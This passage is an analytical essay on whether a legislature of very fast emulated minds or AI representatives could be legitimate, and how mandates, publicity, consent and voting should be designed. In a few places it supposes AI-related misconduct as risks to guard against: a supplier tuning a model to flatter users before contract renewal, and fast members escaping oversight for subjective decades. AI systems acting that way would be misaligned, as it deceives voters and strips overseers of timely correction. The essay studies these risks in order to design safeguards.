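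Danaher uses Amazon's warehouses to illustrate why a rough explanation isn't enough for a government. The software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated goods sit side by side and workers need the software to find anything. The workers know the basic reason for this arrangement, which is that it wastes less space. Danaher argues that citizens needn't know every detail of a decision, but they need to know more than that the system usually gets good results. If officials are going to coerce citizens while treating them as moral equals, citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors behind the decision.

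Deliberative democrats similarly hold, in Weinberg's summary, that legitimacy comes more from the quality of the reasoning behind a decision than from a count of preferences. Participants should have the relevant information, a roughly equal chance to speak, and a willingness to change their minds, and it should be clear how their discussion led to the outcome. Scharpf sees this approach as linking input and output legitimacy, because deliberative democrats choose forms of participation that are likely to produce reasonable results.

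A fast assembly might meet these demands well among its own members, who could spend a thousand days listening to one another with open minds. But their deliberation may not count for anyone else. People accept to some degree that a parliament's deliberation counts for them, perhaps partly because a public argument goes on at the same time, so voters and members hear each other's points. At a speed ratio of 1,000, the assembly would finish before the public argument began.

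Danaher's second premise is less clearly true of a fast assembly. He was thinking mainly of systems that find patterns in huge datasets, whereas the members of a fast assembly argue in words. With a clear record and a long enough delay, citizens might understand its decisions better than those of a parliament that does its real bargaining in private.

Speed could also help members explain themselves. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) grounds democratic legitimacy in public speech and in the exchange between the law and the community, and objects that AI systems cannot engage in public discourse. But a member running at 1,000 times human speed and spending ten subjective minutes on each letter could answer 6,000 constituents in a calendar hour. Weinberg warns that when an AI system personalizes the background material it gives people, they end up discussing the same issue from different sets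 of facts. To prevent this, the 6,000 letters would have to be public, and somebody would have to read them.

Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, suggests weakening Danaher's first premise, so that a lack of understanding counts against a decision's legitimacy without destroying it. Legitimacy then comes in degrees, and a government that wants to use opaque methods has to show why they are worth using. This seems more plausible than Danaher's version, under which much existing legislation would probably be illegitimate.

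Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only by leading to violations of public rights and obligations, and that algorithms don't seem to be subject to those obligations in the relevant sense. Standards meant for human rulers would then apply less strongly to algorithms. This argument would do little to lower these standards for an assembly of emulations, because an emulated senator who thinks and acts as the original would seems to owe the public just as much of an explanation. AI representatives might not have these obligations, but the people who gave them seats still would.

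### If the results are good

On a purely instrumental view, a procedure is legitimate if it leads to good outcomes, and understanding matters only when it contributes to them. This is the most direct defence of a fast assembly. If the assembly could halve the deaths in an epidemic, more people would die if it had to wait for citizens to understand its decisions. Danaher rejects the pure version of this view but takes the benefits seriously. He mentions that understaffed tax offices could use algorithms to find evasion their officials miss, and he thinks it would be a mistake to resist all such systems.

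His objection is that someone who cared only about outcomes could justify cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate. An instrumentalist can reply, as Danaher recognises, that the cruelty is itself an outcome. Likewise, if people suffer from living under laws they can't understand, an instrumentalist can count that suffering as an outcome.

In practice, the instrumental defence is weakest when a fast assembly would need it. Good results can justify a decision only once somebody knows they are good, and deciding faster doesn't make that evidence arrive sooner. Until it arrives, the decision's supporters can only predict good results. Citizens have to judge that prediction by the reasons for it or by the assembly's record on earlier decisions, and a new assembly has no record.

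People also disagree about which results are good. Rymon cites abortion and same-sex marriage as issues on which citizens hold incompatible values, so no calculation can find the best policy. Speed might help members find a compromise, but they can't claim the result is simply better than what other people wanted.

Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that using power wisely does not alone give anyone the right to it. The community must also have authorised the people who hold it, and they must use it within limits. Lazar adds a publicity requirement, which is that those who authorise the power must be able to determine that its holders are meeting these standards. His main reason is equality. Rulers stand above the ruled, but the ruled restore some balance when they can set limits and see whether the rulers keep to them. If they can't see this,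 they have lost that power over their rulers, even when the rulers happen to behave well.

Lazar allows that sufficiently high stakes can override these requirements. This exception would cover an emergency order to shut down a dangerous system, but not a fast assembly's routine business.

An assembly might also have less need for publicity than a parliament does. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) points out that law has to be public to work, because people can't follow rules they haven't heard of. A fast assembly that makes laws for humans must therefore announce them, though not necessarily its reasons, and this gives people at least some chance to criticise the laws or refuse to obey. But government by algorithm can work without publicity, so an assembly that sends instructions straight to computers, for instance to block certain payments, needn't announce anything. Such an assembly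 would need a strict publicity rule because nothing else would force it to be open.

### Hardly anyone follows parliament either

Defenders of a fast assembly could correctly reply that most citizens don't follow the legislatures they already have. As Chomanski notes, learning about policy takes effort and a single vote is very unlikely to change anything, so staying ignorant is often rational. Some cities gave residents mapping software so they could take part in planning, and participation didn't rise. It would be odd to reject a fast assembly for failing to produce attentive citizens when no parliament has produced them.

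A citizen who ignores parliament relies on other people to follow it. Journalists read the bills, opposition parties look for embarrassing clauses, and trade unions and companies watch for anything that affects them. If one of them finds something alarming, the citizen will probably hear about it. One reporter can read the 72,000 words of an ordinary day's debate in an afternoon. To read the 72 million words of the fast assembly's day, a newspaper would need 600 reporters working eight hours every day, and each would see only a small part of the argument.

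Lazar's publicity requirement is consistent with this account, since it concerns what reasonably competent members of the community are able to find out. They don't each have to look, but it isn't enough that somebody could understand the decision in principle. Chomanski imagines a town that must consult its residents before changing a law and invites everyone to a meeting in a place they can reach only by helicopter. Although the meeting is formally open, the town can hardly claim to have consulted the public. Publishing a transcript that takes 600 days to read would exclude the public in much the same way.

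The watchers could use AI systems that read as fast as the assembly talks. Danaher has doubts about giving citizens such assistants, because most people would depend on whoever built them. He also cites chess, where at the time teams of humans and computers played better than either alone. The best human players didn't make the best teams, because they were too inclined to second-guess the machine. A citizen might similarly end up following an assistant's advice without understanding much more than before.

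That objection is serious for a single assistant, but it has less force when several parties and newspapers with opposing interests each use their own. If one system finds a suspicious clause, it can point to the passage so that a person can read it. Citizens then don't have to trust any one system completely, but they need the systems to be independent. If every newspaper rented the same model, they might all miss the same clause. Weinberg observes that a small number of private companies control most of the infrastructure for AI-assisted deliberation.

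If a bill takes effect as soon as it passes, a reporter whose software finds a problem just after the vote can only warn people about a law that already binds them. A fast assembly, like existing legislatures, can be legitimate without every citizen following it, but someone outside it must be able to follow it in time to object.

### Fast citizens and slow citizens

If emulations ever exist, some of them may be citizens. One running at 1,000 times human speed could read the day's 72 million words in under five hours of calendar time. The fast assembly would look like an ordinary parliament to such a citizen, who could write to members during the debate, organise a campaign and reply to a consultation before a biological neighbour had heard of the bill. Even if each had one vote, the emulation could have far more influence.

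A short consultation would be unfair in the same way as Chomanski's helicopter meeting, with speed in place of the helicopter. The unfairness would be worse if speed were for sale. Danaher considers using drugs or implants to help people understand public decisions, which might stop a well-informed elite from taking over if everyone could have them. He doubts that the technology would reach everyone, or that modest improvements would be enough to understand complex algorithms. Speed raises a more basic problem, because a biological person can't think 1,000 times faster without ceasing to be biological, and no democracy could decently ask for that as a condition of being heard.

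Fast citizens could act as watchdogs, since only they could follow the debate live without special tools. But they would mostly notice what affected them. Scharpf thinks majority rule depends on a shared identity, which lets the losers trust that the winners have some regard for them. It isn't clear how much of that trust would survive between people who live through a century and people who live through five weeks in the same period.

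No single delay before an assembly's decisions take effect can be fair to both slow and fast citizens. Thirty calendar days gives slow citizens a modest chance to read a decision and object, but someone running at 1,000 times human speed experiences it as 82 years. If the assembly has just voted to repeal an unjust law, the fast citizen has to live under that law for all that time while slow citizens consider the repeal.

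One partial solution would be to let a law take effect sooner if it affects only fast citizens, but few laws would qualify. Scharpf illustrates how decisions spill over with the German central bank, whose interest-rate policy could put people out of work in France, where nobody had voted for it. A rule about emulations' working hours could similarly change the wages of everyone who competes with them. When a law affects both groups, the slow citizens probably have the stronger claim, because fast citizens can slow down to wait for them, but slow citizens can't speed up.

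### Minimum conditions

Chomanski is probably right that legitimacy comes in degrees, but an assembly still needs a minimum level of it, because good results don't easily make up for a bad procedure. An assembly that fails any of the following conditions could advise a slower body but should not make binding decisions.

1. Citizens or their elected representatives have authorised the assembly, and a public document lists the matters it may decide and the rights it may not touch.
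2. Every decision comes with a statement of reasons that an ordinary citizen can read within an hour. *Beyond transparency* (2025) argues that technical disclosure leaves the public dependent on experts, and asks instead for intelligible justifications of a whole system by standards that politics has set. A fast assembly should at least state who gains, who loses, and which publicly agreed aim makes this acceptable.
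3. Members who voted against the decision write their own part of the statement.
4. A competent outsider can check each step of the argument on which the decision depends.
5. Journalists, rival parties and other groups can compare the statement with the full record, using software that they have chosen themselves. When they should see the record depends on what secrecy would protect.
6. The decision takes effect only after these groups have had time to report and citizens have had time to respond, measured by the calendar. Emergency suspensions can start at once if they expire within days.
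7. A human body has the job of questioning the members, and has the power to act if their answers are unsatisfactory.
8. Slow citizens have as good a chance of being heard as fast ones, so no consultation opens and closes while they are asleep.
9. Somebody independent of the assembly later compares the results with what its members predicted, and publishes the comparison.

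## Writing the mandate

A fast assembly's mandate, the public document that lists what it may decide, should also specify whether members who disagree with their constituents should obey them, as instructed delegates, or follow their own judgement, as trustees. Human representatives can leave this vague because voters can complain to them every week and remove them every few years. If members run 1,000 times faster than their constituents, a complaint that takes a week to arrive reaches them after 19 years of their own time, so the mandate needs to be more exact.

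### Burke's reply to Bristol

The best-known case for the trustee comes from Edmund Burke, whom Bristol elected to the British Parliament in November 1774. The city's other member had told voters that their instructions should bind him. In *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke agreed that a representative should stay in close touch with constituents, give their wishes great weight and put their interests before his own, but he would not give up his judgement to them. He argued that lawmaking is a matter of reasoning, and that when constituents issue orders beforehand, "the determination precedes the discussion" and they decide without having heard the arguments.

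Burke also thought a representative should pursue the good of the whole nation, because Parliament was the assembly of one nation and not a meeting of ambassadors from rival interests. If Bristol wanted something plainly harmful to everyone else, he said, its member should oppose it as firmly as any other member would.

He also complained that under binding instructions, the people who decide may be three hundred miles from the people who hear the arguments. In a fast assembly, even a short delay can separate them as much as that distance did. If a rider covers 100 miles a day, sending a question 300 miles and getting an answer takes six days. A member with a speed ratio of 1,000 experiences the same six-day wait when a constituent takes about nine minutes to reply.

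Speeding up members therefore strengthens Burke's objection to instructions, but not his case for trusting the member. James Madison, a framer of the US Constitution, warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". A bad trustee in a fast assembly could do decades of work before anyone outside noticed.

According to the introduction to Econlib's edition of *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke may well have been right on the issues where he defied his constituents, but he annoyed them so much that he could not win in 1780. He withdrew from the poll, and his patron Lord Rockingham gave him a safe seat, which he held until 1794. It took Bristol's voters six years to remove him, and he still stayed in Parliament. An emulation with friends among the people who run the computers might return even more easily, as another copy.

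### Three questions in place of one

Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* shaped the modern debate, thought theorists should stop trying to choose between the trustee and the delegate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she held that representatives must be free to act on their own understanding of their constituents' interests, and constituents must be free to judge them by what the constituents themselves want. When a representative goes against those wishes, Pitkin would look at the reasons the representative gives. The encyclopedia objects that she never adequately explains how to identify people's interests apart from what they say they want.

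Pitkin's test suits fast members in one way, because they have plenty of time to write out their reasons, but this also gives them time to make a bad reason look good. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed could spend a subjective year polishing its excuse for a single vote and publish it within nine hours. Constituents would do better to see reasons the member wrote down before voting, when it still had to persuade the other members.

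The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld argues in *Representation Rethought* (2009) that the old debate conflates three distinctions: a representative's aims (whose good they pursue), the source of their judgement (whose judgement they rely on), and their responsiveness (how much the prospect of reward or punishment affects what they do). If each distinction has two options, there are eight types of representative instead of two. Burke's ideal member pursued the nation's good, used his own judgement and did not give in to threats. A union negotiator may also use her own judgement, but pursue only her members' good and know that they can sack her.

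Rehfeld's three questions were about human politics, but they also help show what speed changes. If constituents can't get their judgement to a member in time, the member has to use its own. If the next election is thousands of subjective years away, the threat of losing it will hardly matter. A very fast member therefore tends to be independent in both respects, even if the voters thought they were electing a delegate. Speed alone does not settle whether the member should pursue the good of the country or only that of its constituents, so the drafters can still decide this. If they also want the member to follow instructions or fear elections, they have to arrange for the assembly to run less.

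### How quickly instructions go stale

A member who runs continuously at a speed ratio of 1,000 and gets new instructions every calendar month waits 83 subjective years for each set. To provide new instructions every subjective month, constituents would have to send them every 44 minutes, day and night.

Those figures assume that the member never pauses. If it does, the gap is shorter, because only the time it spends running counts.

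| Speed ratio | Gap between monthly instructions if the member never pauses | Gap if it runs for one hour a day | Running time that equals one subjective month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 year | 15 days | 2.5 days |
| 100 | 8.3 years | 4 months | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | 83 years | 3.5 years | 44 minutes |

Pausing the members helps their constituents as much as slowing them down would. If an assembly ran at 1,000 times human speed for one hour a month, its members would experience only about 42 days between monthly instructions, an ordinary interval for a human delegate.

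The same calculation applies to a trustee, whom voters hold to account at elections. With a four-year term and no pauses, elections come 4,000 subjective years apart. To hold one every four subjective years, citizens would have to vote every 35 hours. If the assembly ran for only an hour a month, its members would live through five and a half years between elections, not much more than a human politician does.

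Instructions can also become outdated because the bill changes, not only because time passes. Constituents give instructions on the bill as it stood when they heard about it, and 42 days of hard bargaining can make it a substantially different bill. Drafters who want real delegates should therefore require new instructions after a major change to a bill, even if the last ones are only a day old in the member's time.

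### Promises, predictions and borrowed constituents

In *promissory* representation, one of four kinds distinguished by the Harvard political scientist Jane Mansbridge, constituents judge a representative by whether they kept their campaign promises. When members are fast, a promise is easier to enforce than an instruction, because its text stays the same and software can compare it with every vote a member casts. But a promise covers only what somebody thought of during the campaign. Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, also points out that a citizen's vote communicates little because it is a yes or a no. A winner who made twenty promises can't tell from the result which ones the voters cared about, which is a problem when two of them conflict.

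In *anticipatory* representation, legislators do what they expect voters to reward at the next election. This incentive depends heavily on how long they have to wait. Suppose a member values a reward 1 per cent less for every subjective year of waiting. At a speed ratio of 12, re-election after a four-year term is 48 subjective years away and keeps about 62 per cent of its value. At a ratio of 1,000, it would be worth almost nothing to the member. A member who expects the operator to replace it with a fresh copy before the vote has even less reason to please voters.

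An emulation might still behave well for the sake of its original, who has to go on living among the voters. An AI representative built on a language model has no career to protect, but the company that supplies it wants to keep its contracts and might adjust the model to please users shortly before they renew. Voters could easily mistake this for responsiveness.

*Surrogate* representation occurs when a legislator speaks for people outside their own district. A fast assembly could use this to help a small group scattered across the country, since its members would have time to hear from people whose votes no single member needs. The danger is that fast members will know each other best, because they live at the same speed. An emulation elected to speak for a fishing port may gradually come to speak for emulations in general.

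### Electing someone who already agrees

Mansbridge's remaining form, *gyroscopic* representation, suits emulations best. Voters choose someone whose own values and experience already lead in the direction they want, then let that person decide what to do. In the pure case, voters have no power over the representative and influence the legislature only by choosing who sits in it. Mansbridge distinguishes this from Burke's trustee, who came from a class that supposedly knew better than the voters. A gyroscopic representative may be very much like the voters and need not put the nation first.

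Mansbridge gives two conditions under which it makes sense to choose representatives carefully and supervise them lightly. The representative must already want, for reasons of their own, to do much of what the voters want. The voters must also have good information about those reasons, or about past actions that reveal them. In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, Mansbridge (2008) adds that this approach is efficient when representatives face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and have to act flexibly. All three are true of a fast member.

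An emulation could meet both conditions on the day it takes its seat. If its original has spent thirty years in local politics, voters know which promises she kept and whom she stood up to when she had something to lose. Her emulation starts with the same character and memories. An AI representative has no such history, so voters would have to rely on tests and its supplier's assurances.

A gyroscopic representative acts on its own values rather than responding to the threat of losing votes, so the original's values have to last in the emulation. Human voters choose again every few years and can notice that a representative has changed. But a member who has lived through centuries since the election may share little with the person they chose. Ending its term after a fixed amount of subjective time gives it less time to change.

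Mansbridge also warns that close supervision can make people work worse. In an experiment she cites, people solved three-dimensional puzzles in three sessions. The experimenter paid some of them in the second session, then left the room during the third. Those who had been paid did fewer puzzles in the third session than those who had not. She thinks constant threats and monitoring can similarly weaken a representative's wish to do good work. Puzzle-solving is very different from representing citizens, but the effect might extend to emulations, since they would presumably have much the same psychology as their originals. It is unclear whether language models respond similarly, so the experiment gives no reason to supervise AI representatives lightly.

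### AI delegates with questions nobody asked

Writers usually describe AI representatives as delegates. Lavi, for example, calls each citizen's agent a "political delegate". The description is attractive because it leaves the decision with the citizen. If a designer said the AI would decide what was good for people, the scheme would sound like rule by machines.

But Lavi also compares using such an agent to hiring a lawyer. The client decides what outcome to seek, while the lawyer uses professional judgement about which arguments to make and how to make them. An AI representative would need far more discretion than a lawyer. Suppose its user spends an evening answering 60 questions, and the assembly then votes on 6,000 bills in a year. Even if every answer settled one bill, the agent would have to decide how to vote on the other 99 per cent itself.

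An AI representative could try to predict what its user would say. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes systems in which a language model estimates how people would rate a new statement from what they have said before. The paper also emphasises that people's preferences depend on the setting in which they decide, so they may have no settled opinion to discover. In a deliberative poll, for instance, a random sample of citizens answers questions, hears the arguments, and answers again. The second set of answers indicates what the public would think if it had studied the matter.

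An AI representative therefore has to choose between the opinion its user holds now and the one the user might reach after hearing the debate. If it votes on the predicted opinion, it acts as a trustee, because it overrules the user for the user's own good, but if it keeps to the current one, it ignores everything the assembly has learned. When the user has never considered a question, the representative has no current opinion to follow and has to judge for itself what would suit them. Even if it judges this accurately, the user has not instructed it to vote that way.

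Revel and Pénigaud think tools that represent the collective will should help people understand themselves, not make binding decisions. They are writing about whole publics, but the argument also applies to one person. Taiwan already keeps such tools advisory. Its vTaiwan process uses AI to turn responses to public consultations into proposed rules, which lawmakers can reject (Hersey, 2024, *For better lawmaking, should humans elect AI bots as lawmakers?*).

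In 2024, two candidates offered voters something closer to an AI representative. Each would have held one ordinary office and worked at human speed. Electoral rules required a human candidate, so a man put his own name forward on behalf of each AI.

In Britain's general election in July, Steve Endacott ran in Brighton as the human face of AI Steve, a chatbot and opinion-gathering service. Constituents would chat with it and suggest policies. A panel of human policymakers would receive their ideas, and a second human panel would check the results. Endacott said the AI was "just an enabler" for bringing more voters into policymaking, and he rejected replacing human lawmakers. He won 179 votes. His own polling found that only 9 per cent of the constituency had heard of him, although newspapers around the world had covered the campaign.

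In August, Victor Miller, a librarian, ran in the primary for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming. He promised that Vic, a chatbot based on ChatGPT, would make every decision, and that he would act as its "meat avatar". Miller thought Vic would do better than human politicians because it could read all the documents they are supposed to read. In simulated votes, he got it to answer yes or no. Hersey describes no way for voters to give Vic instructions. Vic received 327 votes, more than two of the human candidates did.

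Miller next planned to run for the city council in 2026 as a "rationally bound delegate", pledged to use AI for all his decisions. The phrase is misleading by Burke's standards, because Miller would be the chatbot's delegate and the chatbot would be a trustee for the city. AI Steve was closer to an instructed delegate, although the two panels could have changed a voter's suggestion a good deal before it became policy.

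The results are weak evidence of which arrangement voters prefer, because so few people knew about Endacott. But the two schemes would work very differently at high speed. If each of AI Steve's panels took a week, a member running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 38 subjective years for an approved policy, while one with Vic's kind of mandate would not have to wait for anyone. An assembly that valued speed above everything would therefore favour Vic's kind of mandate, which gives voters much less control.

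### A compromise nobody foresaw

An invented case shows how much depends on the mandate. A seaside town of 4,000 households elects an emulation of its former harbour master, who promised during the campaign that no family would be left to flood. The residents then instruct her to vote for a new sea wall costing £1.2 billion.

The assembly bargains for eight subjective months, which takes less than six hours at a speed ratio of 1,000. The other members then offer a package that nobody mentioned at the election. The government would move the whole town to higher ground instead of building the wall, with a new house for every household, at a cost of £900 million. The £300 million saved would protect 30,000 households in three towns upriver. The harbour master concludes that the country would gain a great deal. Her own town would be somewhat worse off, because its families would be safe but it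 would lose the harbour and the jobs there.

| Mandate | What decides her vote | Her vote |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed delegate | The residents told her to vote for the wall | Against |
| Trustee for the country, as Burke wanted | Her judgement of the nation's good | For |
| Trustee for the town alone | Her judgement of the town's good | Against |
| Promissory | The package keeps families from flooding, so she would not break her promise | Free to vote for |
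| Anticipatory | At the next election, residents will be halfway through an unpopular move | Against |
| Gyroscopic | She has spent her life keeping the harbour open, which is why they chose her | Against |
| Surrogate for the towns upriver | Their households need the money | For |

Several of these mandates produce the same vote for different reasons, so a small change in the facts would make their votes differ. If the package included a new harbour, the town's trustee and the gyroscopic member might well support it. If engineers showed that the wall would fail within twenty years, both would probably change their minds. The instructed delegate would still have to vote against the package, whatever she had learned in eight months of debate, and Burke would object that this made the debate pointless for her.

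Her position still has some merit, because the residents asked for a wall and nobody has asked them about leaving. A binding instruction may also help her bargain, since the other members know she can't give way and might add the harbour to win her vote. But if every member arrives with binding instructions, they may never reach a deal.

With AI representatives in her place, the outcome would be harder to predict. Each adult in the town might have an agent that knows its user wants the wall but may not know whether the user cares about safety, the house, the harbour or the view. An agent that takes that preference literally will vote against the package, while one that treats the wall as a means of staying dry may vote for it. If most residents rent their agents from one supplier, that supplier's choice about how agents interpret preferences could decide the vote.

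In this case the member should ask the residents. A sea wall takes years to build, so waiting thirty calendar days for an answer would do little harm, and she could remain paused until it came. The residents would then be choosing between the two plans on offer. But if members had to ask about every surprise, their opponents could delay any bill by adding one. A workable mandate would make the member a trustee for most decisions and require her to ask about a few serious ones.

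### Four clauses

A mandate along these lines would need at least the following clauses, given here in wording that would suit the harbour master.

1. Scope: *The member may vote on flood defence and the spending it requires. She shall pursue the good of the whole country. She may not vote on elections, on her own term or on the computers that run the assembly.* Without the second sentence, she could reasonably vote either way on the package and claim to be a faithful trustee. Everything outside the scope stays with the human legislature.

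2. Default rule: *Where the constituents have given no instruction, the member shall use her own judgement. Before voting, she shall record her reasons and the main views among her constituents that she has set aside.* A stricter default would be wise for AI representatives, because language models are probabilistic and may answer the same question differently each time. If repeated runs disagree about a user's vote, the agent should abstain. If most agents in a constituency abstain, the question should go back to the people, since otherwise the few whose users happened to mention the subject would decide for everyone.

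3. Duty to refer back: *The member shall ask her constituents before she votes to break a campaign promise or a standing instruction, to take away a legal right, or to make people leave their homes. She shall remain paused until they answer or thirty calendar days have passed.* The package would trigger this clause twice over, because it cancels the wall and moves the town. If no answer comes in time, the default rule applies, so silence can't block a bill for ever. Citizens also need a practical way of answering, and the clause is worthless without one.

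4. Grounds for removal: *The constituents may remove the member for voting outside her scope, concealing her reasons or failing to refer back. Her mandate ends in any case at the next election or after four subjective years, whichever comes first.* An unpopular vote within her scope is not on the list, because a trustee who could lose her seat for one would soon behave like a delegate. Removal must also cover her other copies and every saved state, meaning a stored copy of her at one moment from which the operator could restart her. At a speed ratio of 1,000, the limit of four subjective years lets her run for 35 hours between elections, or about 44 minutes a month.

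## Choosing and building the members

A mandate helps constituents only if the member carrying it resembles them. A designer could fill the seats with emulations of elected politicians, emulations of citizens drawn by lot, composites that merge many people into one mind, or one AI representative per citizen. Because people have so far built only AI representatives and some crude composites, nearly all the evidence about how faithfully members represent people comes from language models.

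### Four ways to fill the seats

Voters would find an emulated politician the easiest member to understand, because they already know how to elect politicians. They choose the original, she lets someone emulate her brain, and the emulation takes her constituency's seat. But the emulation would then be doing work that only the original had agreed to. Bostrom and Shulman think an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it, but they warn that consent is an unreliable safeguard when someone has engineered it. The *host*, meaning whoever operates the computers on which the members run, could easily engineer consent. If an emulation refused the job, the host could restart it from a saved state and ask again in different words until it agreed. The assembly should therefore ask each emulation only once, in front of a witness, and accept a refusal.

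Copying affects who elects a representative. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds. In a constituency of 70,000 voters, a candidate whom all of them opposed could win by making 70,001 copies of one loyal supporter, if each copy had a vote. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally made copies, even if those copies matter morally as much as anyone else.

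Legal copies would still need a voting rule. In many democracies a new person waits 18 years for a vote, but a copy running at 1,000 times human speed lives through 18 subjective years in under a week, so any waiting period would have to run in calendar time. Dividing one person's vote among their copies, as a reply to *Ideas wanted* suggested, avoids that problem, but copies who had lived apart for centuries and might agree on nothing would still share one vote. Equal votes may not be the right aim. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider digital minds whose claims to resources and influence might be stronger than any human's.

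Drawing citizens by lot avoids campaigns and should produce a chamber that resembles the public, if most of those drawn agree to serve. Citizens' assemblies already struggle to get people to give up a few weekends. Suppose an official draws 10,000 names and only 200 people agree to have their brains emulated. The official can balance the 200 by age, sex and region, but they will all still be the sort of person who would agree to emulation. Members drawn by lot also represent the public as a whole rather than a constituency, so no particular group of voters can instruct or remove them.

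Under a lottery, equality means an equal chance of a seat. If every copy held a ticket, someone with 999 copies would have 1,000 times the chance of a neighbour with none. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities as a group. In a lottery, an original and all their copies would then share one ticket.

The composite built from donated memories, described earlier, would need no tickets, because its builders would merge duplicates. But merging would also remove the record of how many people had each experience. If ten thousand people lost their jobs when the same factory closed, their memories would be very similar, and the builders might merge them into one.

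Gudiño-Rosero (2026) built much more modest composites in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. He used Swiss parliamentary data to map each lawmaker's record on a topic, connected the maps to language-model agents, and grouped the agents by party. The agents in each party then deliberated, and he examined whether their joint statements covered a wider range of the party's views than its official communications did. He points out that a twin of one person can be checked against that person's preferences, while a collective twin has to combine many views without losing their diversity. An examiner therefore can't ask any one person whether a composite member is accurate.

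With one AI representative per citizen, each user consents for themselves and has one vote, so users appear to be exactly equal. This equality depends on a register, because software costs almost nothing to copy. Low and Duys, who built a platform for such agents, warn in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that somebody could send in several agents, or push one towards an extreme position to shift the result in their favour.

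| Members | Who has to consent | Whom they represent | What copying could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated politicians | The original and the emulation | The voters of a constituency | Stuff the electorate |
| Emulated citizens drawn by lot | Everyone drawn, and their emulations | The public as a whole | Buy extra chances of a seat |
| Composites | Everyone whose memories or records go in, ideally | Whoever the builders include | Little, if they merge duplicates |
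| One AI representative per citizen | Each user | That user | Give one user several votes |

### What counts as a faithful member

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest definition of faithfulness. Roughly, a representative is faithful if the group reaches an outcome as good for its participants as the one it would have reached with the human present. The paper considers requiring the representative to say exactly what the human would have said, but rejects this as too strict, because wording and style may not affect the result, and also too lax, because a small discrepancy in one step of a debate can grow in later steps.

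Their measure compares outcomes instead:

R = max L( E[Q(outcome with the humans)], E[Q(outcome with the representatives)] )

Here Q is a payoff function, which gives the value of an outcome to each participant. E is the average over many runs of the debate, since the same people might reach different outcomes in different runs. L measures the gap between the two averages. The maximum is over all the decision procedures and payoff functions considered, so a representative has to do well in the worst case. Jarrett and colleagues call R "representativity", although a lower R means a better representative.

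By this standard, an emulation of the harbour master could be much ruder than she is and still be faithful, if the town ended up with an equally good deal. But in a large assembly, if a bill passes by 300 votes, replacing one member with a coin flip doesn't change the outcome, so the coin flip would count as a perfect representative. An examiner therefore has to use close votes or replace many members at once.

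The comparison also requires a debate that the human could have attended. No human can take part in a debate running at 1,000 times human speed, so an examiner can measure faithfulness only at human speed and has to hope it holds at higher speeds.

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea with data from 1,662 Habermas Machine debates among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom, in groups of three to five. Each participant wrote an opinion on a divisive political question, a language model drafted a consensus statement, each participant criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers trained two smaller models to write the criticisms in people's place, and tested them on people and questions excluded from the training data.

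In one debate, a participant accepted a tax on wealth but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model, representing this person, generated a reply that endorsed the draft and praised its nuance without mentioning the concern. The larger model's reply also endorsed the draft but added that the tax shouldn't be so severe that people left, so only this reply would have given the objection a chance of affecting the revision.

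Replacing people's criticisms with those of untrained models made the final statements clearly worse for those people, while trained models caused little or no loss. When an AI judge compared final statements, the gap between the smaller untrained model and the ceiling was 13 per cent when one person's criticism was imitated and 30 per cent when everyone's was. Jarrett and colleagues think the drafting model tends to disregard outlying criticisms, which would hide the errors of a single bad representative.

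The results are encouraging but narrow. The humans still wrote their own opinions, and the models replaced them only in criticizing a draft. Nobody asked the participants how much they agreed with the final statement, so another model estimated it. Jarrett and colleagues say their representatives are for simulation and should not replace human accountability in decisions.

### Predicting what people want

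An early test of AI representatives used Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers on a website called Brazucracia compared pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) took 8,719 of these choices, made by 267 people among 67 proposals. They trained six language models on the choices of half the participants and tested how well the models predicted the choices of the other half.

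Four of the models were right between 69 and 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They usually beat a "bundle rule", which assumes that people always prefer the proposals of the candidate on their own side. For example, when left-wing participants chose one of Lula's proposals, the bundle rule was right 71 per cent of the time, and every model was right at least 80 per cent of the time. The models could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where party loyalty can't be used to predict the answer.

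However, the models had only a few demographic facts about the people in the test half, so two people with the same profile would have received the same prediction. The models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people who had been to college than for those who had not. Some models' answers also changed when the two proposals swapped places. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready for a full system of this kind. The models they used are now obsolete, but later researchers with better models and far more personal data have found similar problems.

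The most optimistic results come from agents that Park and colleagues built from long interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes how they scored the agents relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. If a person repeats 80 per cent of her answers two weeks later, and her agent matches 60 per cent, the agent scores 60 / 80, or 0.75. On a standard American survey of social attitudes, the interview-based agents scored 0.83. Agents given only demographic facts scored 0.74, so most of the higher score was available without the interview. On economic games, where people make choices about money, the interview-based agents scored 0.66.

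Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a tougher test. They gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the person and this "digital twin" in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy by how close the two answers were. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when its human answered 5 scores 0.833.

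| What the model knew | Average accuracy | Average correlation with the human's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

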